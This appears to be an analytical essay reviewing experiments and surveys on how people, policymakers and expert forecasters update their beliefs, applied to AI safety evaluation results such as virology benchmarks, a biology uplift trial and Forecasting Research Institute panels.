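When participants put the chance that someone was over 21 at between 40% and 50% and the AI then said "over 21", they raised their estimate by about 8 percentage points. Bayes' rule, applied to the AI's actual hit rates, would have raised it by about 24. When participants started at 10% or less, the same verdict raised their estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% on average, while Bayes' rule would have raised it to about 7% at most. Participants therefore under-reacted when they were unsure and over-reacted when the AI contradicted a confident estimate. Grether's equation can't produce this pattern because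 it predicts the smallest percentage-point changes near 0% and 100%.

A different rule fitted better. Under it, a person keeps her belief if it already agrees with the message, and otherwise moves part of the way to the nearest belief that does. This explains why 78.6% of the answers in the experiment didn't change. By analogy, a reader who already thinks a model is probably dangerous may not change her belief when the model fails a safety test, even though the failure should make her more certain.

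The participants in these experiments did not judge safety evaluations, and probably few of them were policymakers. Other researchers have tested policymakers with results from real studies. An assistant's right and wrong answers are also much easier to interpret than a system card.

### What can distort the measurement

Experiments that use real AI safety results lack the main advantage of the card experiments, a known likelihood ratio. Kovach and colleagues note that when people don't know how a message came about, there is no single correct Bayesian answer to compare theirs with unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

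Even the informed participants knew how often the AI was wrong, but not whether it was wrong about the same faces as they were. If a tall teenager in a suit fools both the participant and the AI, the AI's agreement is weak evidence, and a participant who suspects such shared errors is right not to change their judgment much. The comparison with Bayes' rule above assumes that participants and the AI make mistakes independently. Readers of safety results face the same difficulty, because two evaluations that agree may share a flaw, such as using questions the model has already seen.

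Experimenters can ask participants how often they think the test is wrong and check whether they act on that view, but this can't show whether the view was reasonable.

The wording of the question matters too. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2021) compared the inferences people made from information with how they revised forecasts based on the same information. People under-reacted when they made inferences, but Augenblick and colleagues cite the study as evidence that other kinds of question can produce over-reaction. In AI safety, people make an inference when they answer "Does this model have the ability?" and a forecast when they answer "How many people will AI attacks kill by 2030?" We might not learn much about one kind of answer from a study that tested only the other.

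Participants may also answer in the way they think the researcher wants. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *The study of statistical intuitions*, listed this among the hazards of experiments that question the same person more than once, and added that people interpret an experimenter's messages by the ordinary rules of conversation. People don't usually mention something unless it matters, so someone who estimates a risk, reads a paragraph and then estimates the risk again can easily conclude that the paragraph was meant to change her mind.

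*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes informal polls of about 570 Americans over four rounds. Each person was asked how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it and answered the question again. Ten of the arguments said that AI is dangerous, and the other was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

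In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, although many of those who lowered theirs called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and when it removed them, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

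The dummy argument was among the three worst at raising estimates but among the three that seemed most compelling, and overall its results were similar to those of the real arguments. The polls therefore give little reason to think that people were responding to what the arguments said. Without the dummy argument, AI Impacts might have taken the small average rise in estimates for persuasion.

An argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising participants' estimates, and participants may have been reasonable to respond this way. A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. For many participants, the argument was therefore evidence that their estimates were too high. A researcher who assumed that it should raise everyone's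 estimate would have recorded these people as updating in the wrong direction.

The answer format also mattered. People who answered on a slider changed their estimates more, in both directions, than those who typed a number or pressed a button for a range. This is probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place, so some apparent changes of mind were only imprecise slider placement. People who used buttons also gave much lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because buttons marked "<1%" and "1-5%" made low answers seem reasonable.

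Grether's equation also cannot handle answers of exactly 0% or 100%, because their log odds are infinite, so researchers have to replace them with less extreme values. Kovach and colleagues used 0.5% and 99.5%. With that choice, a participant who goes from 0% to 5% has multiplied her odds by about 10. If they had used 0.1% instead of 0.5%, she would have multiplied them by more than 50. One AI Impacts participant dropped from 26% to 0% after rating an argument four out of five, and the size of that revision depends almost entirely on the value the analyst substitutes for 0%.

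*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares gave the talk himself, on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

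The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only about 6 points. The median exaggerates the change because participants chose among seven ranges, so it could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of another. A third of the audience raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and 61% chose the same range both times. How much a move of one range changes the odds also depends on the starting range. Taking the middle of each range, moving from "under 5%" to "5-20%" multiplies the odds by more than five, while moving from "40-60%" to "60-80%" only a little more than doubles them.

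People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This roughly fits Bayes' rule, since people shouldn't update again on an argument they have already heard and weighed, but it would also happen if newcomers were simply easier to sway.

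Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as further evidence that these people had really changed their minds. They may be right, but a good speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not the arguments deserve it. Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a talk, so the survey can't show whether the audience moved too far or not far enough. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher number after an hour of warnings, and that those who chose to attend were already unusually worried. The study also had no comparison group, such as a similar audience answering the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, so it can't show how much of the shift came from the talk itself.

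## How do policymakers revise their beliefs when shown study results?

The experiments with policymakers used results from studies of public programmes, such as school meals or tax reminders. None used AI test results, so the experiments can only suggest how officials might respond to such results.

### An experiment at two development banks

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people. They reached 180 of them at week-long workshops where the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank bring government officials and researchers together to plan evaluations of particular programmes, and the other 220 by video call or at the banks' headquarters. About a fifth of the 400 were policymakers, such as government programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or "policy practitioners", mostly staff of the banks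 and other aid agencies. The policymakers ranked below minister, but Vivalt and Coville point out that senior officials often rely on briefings from people like them.

Each participant imagined a programme, such as cash payments to families, in a place where 90% of children already went to school. They used sliders to spread their probability over a range of possible effects on enrolment, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. The centre of this distribution shows what the participant expected, and its width shows how sure they were.

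She then saw two invented results. In the "good news" version, one was 2 points above her own guess and the other was 1 point below it. In the "bad news" version, one was 2 points below and the other was 1 point above. The results came with a narrow confidence interval (a range that shows how precise a result is), a wide one or none. The researchers assigned the version and the type of interval at random, then asked her to set the sliders again.

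### How much weight a result deserves

When a belief and a result both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the result)

Variance measures how spread out a belief or result is, so a precise result has low variance. The weight k is the fraction of the way a reader should move from her old estimate to the result.

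An official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 points, with a variance of 4, and then reads a study that found a rise of 8 points. If the study's result also has a variance of 4, k is 0.5, so she should move half of the way towards it, to 5.5. If its variance is 16, k is 0.2, so she should move only a fifth of the way, to 4.0. With 95% margins of error, a report would show the two results as 8 points give or take about 4, and 8 points give or take about 8.

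Variance neglect means weighting precise and imprecise results more similarly than their precision warrants. If this official treated the variance of 4 as 6 and the variance of 16 as 10, her new estimates would be 5.0 and 4.4. The gap between them would shrink from 1.5 points to about 0.6. She would under-react to the precise study and over-react to the imprecise one, much as the card players in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment did with strong and weak evidence.

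Vivalt and Coville also tested whether people give more weight to good news. They model this bias as seeing every result as slightly better than it is, and the median policymaker in their sample added about half a point to each result. With k at 0.5, the result of 8 would then move the official's estimate from 3 to about 5.8 instead of 5.5. An equally surprising bad result of −2 would lower her estimate from 3 to about 0.8 instead of 0.5.

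### What the officials did

Policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did. They were also more certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news. When the most extreme answers were excluded, k was about 0.17 higher for people who saw good news than for those who saw bad news. A stricter cut-off reduced the difference to about 0.08, which could have been due to chance. The evidence for variance neglect was weaker. Only one of three tests was statistically significant, and another pointed slightly the other way. All three were significant in a separate sample of about 1,000 online workers.

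The experiment's design may partly explain these uneven results. The two invented study results were, on average, only half a point from a participant's own guess, so a quarter-point error on the sliders would change her measured weight, k, by 0.5. Only 55% of the measured weights fell between 0 and 1, where any reasonable weight should be.

Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in either bias among policymakers, practitioners and researchers. This is some evidence against the idea that policymakers read studies much worse than researchers do. But the sample included only about 84 policymakers, and Vivalt and Coville acknowledge that it may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

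To estimate the effect of the biases over time, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six new studies. She came to expect an effect of 4.5 points, while someone following Bayes' rule would expect 4.1. Her 95% credible interval, the range in which she was 95% sure the true effect lay, was 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 under Bayes' rule. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying heavily on these numbers, which depend on the starting beliefs and on what the studies find.

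Another limitation of the 31% is that it measures the effect of trusting studies too much in general, rather than variance neglect as they define it. Their simulation subtracts a fixed amount, about 1, from the variance of every result. A reader who does this becomes overconfident, but she doesn't treat precise and imprecise studies more alike. In the worked example, she would treat variances of 4 and 16 as 3 and 15 and arrive at about 5.9 and 4.1, a wider gap than Bayes' rule gives.

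In another part of the survey, 308 participants saw real results and divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to that programme and 5.7 points more to research. So officials may consider imprecision when deciding what to fund, even if it has little effect on the beliefs they state.

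### Sample sizes instead of confidence intervals

Vivalt and Coville suspected that people find confidence intervals hard to interpret. They gave online workers 100 tokens to spend on study results of varying precision, which could help the workers win a prize for an accurate guess. They presented the same precision sometimes as a confidence interval and sometimes as a sample size. The table shows the average number of tokens workers offered.

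| How the offer described precision | Most precise result | Least precise result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| 99% confidence interval | 24.0 | 18.5 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| What Bayes' rule implies | 39.8 | 4.9 |

When shown 95% intervals, workers offered only 5 tokens more for the most precise result than for the least precise one, when they should have offered about 35 more. When shown sample sizes, they offered about 11 more, still less than a third of what Bayes' rule implies. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, although the two carry the same information, perhaps because they took "99%" as a mark of quality.

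This experiment involved no policymakers, and about 90% of the workers failed its attention checks, so the results come from an unusually careful minority. Vivalt and Coville tested a different change on the officials and researchers, in a warm-up question about temperatures. Participants moved further towards the new information when it included the range covering the middle half of the data as well as a confidence interval. This is an improvement only for people who would otherwise have moved too little.

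### Mayors and education officials

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, to predict how much a programme for young children would raise cognitive skills in their own municipality. The officials then bid for the findings of real studies, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36, for a finding.

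Hjort and colleagues found that officials who learned a result moved their beliefs about a third of the way towards it. This isn't necessarily under-reaction, because Bayes' rule also requires only a partial move when someone already has some confidence in their belief. The study didn't measure how sure the officials were beforehand, so it can't show how far each official should have moved.

Officials appear to have paid attention to sample size. Two of the studies had about 125 participants each, while the others had 1,420 and 4,667. Officials moved about 46% of the way towards the results of the large studies and 33% of the way towards those of the small ones. Hjort and colleagues suggest that the difference should have been larger. If sampling error were the only source of doubt, an official who gave a study of 130 people a weight of one third should give a study of 1,420 a weight of about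 85%. But a larger sample doesn't resolve doubts about whether results from another country apply in Brazil, so it was reasonable for officials to give the large studies somewhat less weight than that.

Officials varied widely around these averages. About 28% didn't change their predictions, 15% moved them away from the result, and 13% moved them past it. Some who seemed not to move may have moved slightly, because officials could answer only in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, or about half the gain from a year of high school in Brazil. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues didn't find that officials gave extra weight to good news.

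Researchers also tested whether research changes what governments do. At a convention of 1,818 mayors, they invited a random group to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality was sending such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were sending them. The letters are cheap and bring in money, so this is close to the easiest case for evidence to change policy. A law that imposes costs on a powerful industry would be much harder to pass.

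The mayors in the prediction experiment revised their beliefs within minutes of seeing a result. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, tested whether such revisions last. She asked 2,079 officials in American state and local education agencies to predict how much charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would raise maths scores in a poor urban district. On average, the officials expected almost no effect. She then showed some of them researchers' estimate of a sizeable gain, and showed others the same estimate with a short explanation of how the researchers had used lotteries for school places to reach it.

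At first the explanation made no difference. Officials moved 35.5% of the way to the estimate without it and 34.3% with it. Six weeks later, those who had seen only the number were 7.2% of the way there, while those who had also seen the explanation were 20.2% of the way. Nakajima concludes that the initial reaction to the bare number was mostly not real learning. Officials may instead have learned the number and then forgotten it because they had nothing to connect it to. Either way, an experiment that measures beliefs right after showing a result can greatly exaggerate the lasting effect.

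The explanation didn't change what officials recommended. In the follow-up survey, they ranked education issues for their own agencies, and those who had seen the explanation gave charter schools about the same priority as everyone else. An official can accept that a policy works and still think other issues are more urgent.

Nakajima also asked officials to choose between pairs of studies without seeing the findings. They preferred larger studies and studies from districts like their own, but they didn't prefer randomised experiments to studies that simply compared charter pupils with other pupils. Randomised experiments are better at separating a school's effect from existing differences between its pupils and others, and under federal guidance, these officials should treat them as the strongest evidence. Officials who scored higher on a test of scientific reasoning were more likely to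 choose the experiments.

### When the evidence suits the other side

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested whether elected local and state officials in the United States resist expert evidence that contradicts their ideology, on subjects such as needle exchanges, rent control and bans on genetically modified organisms. Officials in both parties moved towards the evidence, regardless of which side it supported. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code and reproduced his results almost exactly, with minor inconsistencies. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but they did not repeat the experiment with new officials.

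An experiment with 232 elected local officials had a similar result. The researchers' article in Good Authority, *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, reports that strong evidence from several large studies raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, barely changed it. The policies included rent control, which liberals tend to favour, and stand-your-ground laws, which conservatives tend to favour. Ideology sometimes mattered; conservatives, for example, found even the strong evidence for cash assistance less persuasive. The experiment measured support for policies, so it can't show whether officials' beliefs about the facts changed by the right amount.

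Danish researchers found more bias when they surveyed the country's city councillors. They invited all 2,445, and 954 responded. Some councillors saw fictitious figures on parents' satisfaction with a public and a private school, while others saw the same kind of figures for "school A" and "school B". One school satisfied 84% of parents and the other 75%, but councillors had to work this out from the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents. They were more likely to pick the wrong school as the better one when the figures contradicted their views on private provision of public services.

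The researchers expected that more evidence would reduce this bias, but councillors relied more on their existing attitudes when they had more figures to interpret. According to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, the pattern was the same for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery. Ordinary voters gave largely the same results, so politicians' experience with policy information did not protect them from the bias. Similarly, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) found in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* that American officials knew the facts better than the public but were just as divided by party over them.

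These findings may be compatible. In the American experiments on policy evidence, officials read what experts or studies had concluded. The Danish councillors had to work out the conclusion themselves from raw numbers, and an unwelcome answer may have made them less willing to check their arithmetic. If that explains the difference, politicians are more likely to misread a table than a plainly stated finding. But the experiments also differed in country, subject and what they measured, and none compared a table with a stated conclusion.

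### How much of this applies to AI results?

The findings on precision probably carry over best to AI safety evaluations, because they don't depend on the subject of the study. In Righetti's hypothetical laboratory trial, AI raised graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 6 points. With 1,000 in each group, it would be about 2. The experiments suggest that officials would give the larger trial more weight, but not enough, and that they might do better if they saw both the number of participants and a confidence interval.

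However, officials who have learned to look for large samples could put too much trust in a benchmark with thousands of questions, which can still miss an ability. The officials Nakajima studied were indifferent to whether a study was a randomised experiment, which gives some reason to worry about this. Her follow-up also suggests that an official who reads only a model's score in a headline may soon stop using that score.

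Vivalt and Coville also simplified the task by telling participants that the studies repeated one another on the same programme. But AI evaluators test different models with different methods, and a newer model can make last year's result outdated, so an official may have good reason to give an AI result a low k.

The finding that policymakers give extra weight to good news is the hardest to apply to AI safety evaluations. Nearly everyone wants more children in school, so Vivalt and Coville could treat a higher number as good news for every participant. A high score on a test of hacking ability may please a minister who wants a successful national AI industry and alarm one responsible for protecting hospitals from cyberattacks. If both tend to see what they hope for, the first will overestimate the model's ability and the second will underestimate it. Their errors could cancel out in an average,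 making officials look unbiased.

A legislator who has spent a year promoting a bill on AI testing may be disappointed to learn that the latest model passed its safety tests. To study whether officials' hopes bias how they respond to AI safety results, researchers would need to ask each official beforehand which result they hoped to see.

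## How did experts revise risk forecasts after AI safety results?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions from specialists, superforecasters and the public, has come closest to measuring how people revise their beliefs after real AI safety results. In its surveys, FRI asks people how likely a disaster is, and then how likely it would be if AI models reached some score or ability. The second answer is a conditional forecast, a probability that someone gives in advance, assuming a particular result.

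Conditional forecasts partly make up for the missing likelihood ratio. If a biologist said beforehand that a result would double her estimate of a risk, but her estimate doesn't change after that result comes in, she has either under-reacted or changed her mind about what the test means.

### A threshold that models crossed early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, FRI, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen scenarios describing something AI models could do by early 2026.

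The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% in a scenario where a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses. These figures are consistent only if an expert gave that scenario at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The experts did think the scenario was remote, and most expected models to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040.

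The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and SecureBio then ran the comparison on existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey. According to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models had probably also crossed another threshold, on long written questions about creating biological threats. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the best models at about 52% on one version of the virology test, compared with about 22% for experts.

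Taken at face value, the conditional forecast implied that the median expert's risk estimate should rise fivefold. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have surveyed the panel again to check whether it did.

In August 2025 or later, some months after o3 had matched the virologists, FRI asked a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question about 2028. Their median forecast was also 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, not only those that killed 100,000 people. If the second panel had given the virology result the weight that the first panel said it deserved, its median forecast should have been nearer 1.5%. The lower forecast looks like under-reaction, but the two panels had different members, and nobody recorded how many in the second had heard of the result.

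The experts may also have had good reasons to stay at 0.3%. Before a model passes a test, an expert has to imagine what it would be like, and she may imagine something close to a skilled colleague. Once it has passed, she can try it and may find it much less capable. The forecasts also depended on safeguards. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An expert who expected such measures could barely change her forecast after hearing about o3.

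The 1.25% figure also casts some doubt on the 1.5%. A world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza is surely more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a written test, yet the median expert gave the first a slightly lower risk. With 46 people, sampling error could explain the order of the two figures, but it is harder to explain why they are so close. The experts seem to have recognized that each scenario was alarming without judging very well how much more alarming one was than the other. The card players in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment had similar trouble telling strong evidence from weak.

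The panel was also unusual. According to the online essay *We don't know how concerned experts are*, FRI invited about 1,500 experts and only 3% completed the survey, perhaps because the invitation warned that it would take 5 to 15 hours. The essay concludes that readers should not update much on the results. That seems right for the 0.3%, since people willing to spend that long on questions about epidemics may worry about them more than their colleagues do. It is less clear that they would also exaggerate how much a test result should matter.

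### A trial with laboratory work

The virology test measures a model's knowledge. The nonprofit Active Site ran an uplift trial in the summer of 2025 to find out whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

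The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show much about how far AI helps. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

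Other results favoured AI. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), and of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They used this analysis because the one they had planned had too few successes to work with, so its result deserves less trust than one from a planned analysis.

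The participants' own opinions of AI also changed during the trial. Between weeks two and eight, people who had AI came to think that it helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were in, FRI asked its second panel to predict what share of novices would finish all three tasks. The table gives the median predictions, which Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

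| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median prediction of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the actual percentages and virologists were furthest off, though Parry and colleagues warn that the groups are small and the differences between them noisy. The virologists were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI's relative effect. Their medians imply that AI would make success about a third more likely, close to the pooled analysis's estimate of 1.4 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the chance of success. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how often beginners would succeed, with or without AI.

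The trial was therefore strong evidence against a 27% success rate with AI, but only weak evidence against AI doubling the success rate. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, a result as low as 4 in 77 would occur less than once in a million trials, so anyone who had expected 27% should have abandoned that estimate completely. But suppose a forecaster gave even odds to AI making no difference (6% succeed either way) and AI doubling the success rate (from 4% to 8%). The trial's result is only about 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the rate, so she should end up about 72% sure that AI makes no difference.

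### What they did with the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result and one another's predictions. They sharply lowered their forecasts of the success rate with AI, from 27% for the 2025 models to a median of 7% for a repeat of the trial with newer models in 2026 and 11% for a repeat in 2030. They also thought it less likely than before that novices could complete the full process of building a virus.

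Their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 changed much less. Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that "most forecasters" revised slightly down, but only 40% did, and the median individual change was zero.

Even the fall in the median is uncertain. The main text gives the initial median as 0.3% for all 77 people, but a footnote gives 0.2% for that group and 0.3% for the 65 who came back. If the footnote is right, leaving out the other twelve shifts the median by as much as the trial did.

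Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, though. Of the 35 people who changed their forecasts, 26 lowered them and 9 raised them. If they had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 0.6% of the time. Copying one another can't easily explain the drop either, because forecasts ranged from 0.005% at the 25th percentile to 1% at the 75th, so people would have moved towards the median from both sides. Seeing the other forecasts may well explain why the second set of answers was more tightly bunched, but something else lowered the group's forecasts.

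The trial may not have caused the revisions. FRI had no comparison group of forecasters who answered twice without learning the result, so three months of other news could have had the same effect. Parry and colleagues found that 6 of the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results lowered their outbreak forecasts, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. If surprise at the result had driven the revisions, the people who got it most wrong should have changed their forecasts more often. The equal shares are a reason to doubt that explanation, but they don't settle the matter, because the groups are small and even the best predictors probably expected more from AI than the trial found.

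### Was the revision too small?

The forecasters' own conditional forecasts are a natural standard for judging their revisions. FRI asked them how likely an outbreak would be if the trial were repeated in 2026 with various results. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast was 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it was 1.3%, and if only 5% did, it was 0.3%.

One way to use these figures suggests that the forecasters under-reacted. They had expected about 27% to succeed with AI, and about 5% did. On their own scale, that gap is roughly the difference between a risk of 0.7% and a risk of 0.3%, a 2.3-fold reduction in the odds. They lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%, a 1.5-fold reduction. Measured in log odds, they made a little under half of the required change, much like participants in the experiments on AI accuracy.

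The same figures can also be a sign of over-reaction. The forecasters had put the risk at 0.3% if a trial found that AI gave no advantage. After seeing such a trial, they put it at 0.2%.

Neither calculation is sound, because the hypothetical results concerned a later trial. A 25% success rate in 2026 would mean that AI had improved very quickly since 2025, and a forecaster would expect still better models by 2028. The real result concerned models that would be three years old by then. It could rule out a danger in 2025 while being only weak evidence about 2028, so a forecaster could reasonably respond to it less than to the hypothetical one. A fairer comparison would use what each forecaster said in advance about the 2025 trial and track individual answers instead of the group's median.

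The outbreak question also covers much more than AI. FRI counted accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate attacks, and some attackers would need no help from a model. If two thirds of a forecaster's 0.3% came from such causes, she should have lowered her forecast only to 0.2%, the final median, even if the trial had convinced her that AI added no risk. Righetti, who co-wrote both the trial and the first FRI study, makes a similar separation in his bioterrorism model, where laboratory success is only one of six factors.

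The forecasters sharply revised their estimates of what novices can do in a laboratory, but only slightly revised their estimates of whether an outbreak will happen. A careful person could do both, so the surveys don't establish that they under-reacted. Their forecasts for a 2026 repeat of the trial are perhaps more questionable. With 77 people, the trial put the success rate with AI between about 2% and 13%, and newer models might be better, yet the middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters may have given too little weight to the trial's imprecision, and the policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's experiment may have made the same mistake.

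### A panel that answers again and again

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

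In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers.

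| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. The public hardly changed its forecasts. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, so some people made large changes in opposite directions even though the average changes were small.

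Nobody can credit these changes to a safety evaluation, because FRI did not ask panelists what had changed their minds. Over the nine months, they could have read about dozens of new models, test results, investments and laws, and many will have used the models themselves. The question also measures how much panelists expect AI to matter, for good or ill, so someone who became more hopeful about medicine and someone who became more afraid of cyberattacks would both have raised their forecasts.

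In its spring survey, FRI asked panelists to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model that was already close to these year-end forecasts, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

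This was a small natural experiment. Some panelists may have answered in the three days after METR's announcement, and FRI could compare them with those who answered earlier. Late respondents might differ from early ones in other ways, and few may have noticed the announcement, but this comparison would come closer to isolating the effect of a single result than a nine-month average can. FRI's account of the survey doesn't include one.

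The two surveys that followed don't show how experts revised their risk forecasts after safety results. In May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. These forecasts are also conditional, but they depend on the general pace of progress, so they don't show how much any one test result should change a panelist's estimate. The next survey was about benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* doesn't mention repeating an earlier question about risk.

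In their written explanations for the May and June survey, panelists who expected a government to restrict the release of a model fairly soon pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, which they took as evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived. But a company may hold back a model for several reasons.

### Wrong in opposite directions

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well models will do on tests. They expected models to match virologists' test scores after 2030, but models had done so by April 2025. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites this as a sign that the median expert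 substantially underestimates progress.

That result was weaker evidence than it sounds. A reader commented under the article that the 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The gain was therefore two problems, which does not amount to five years of progress.

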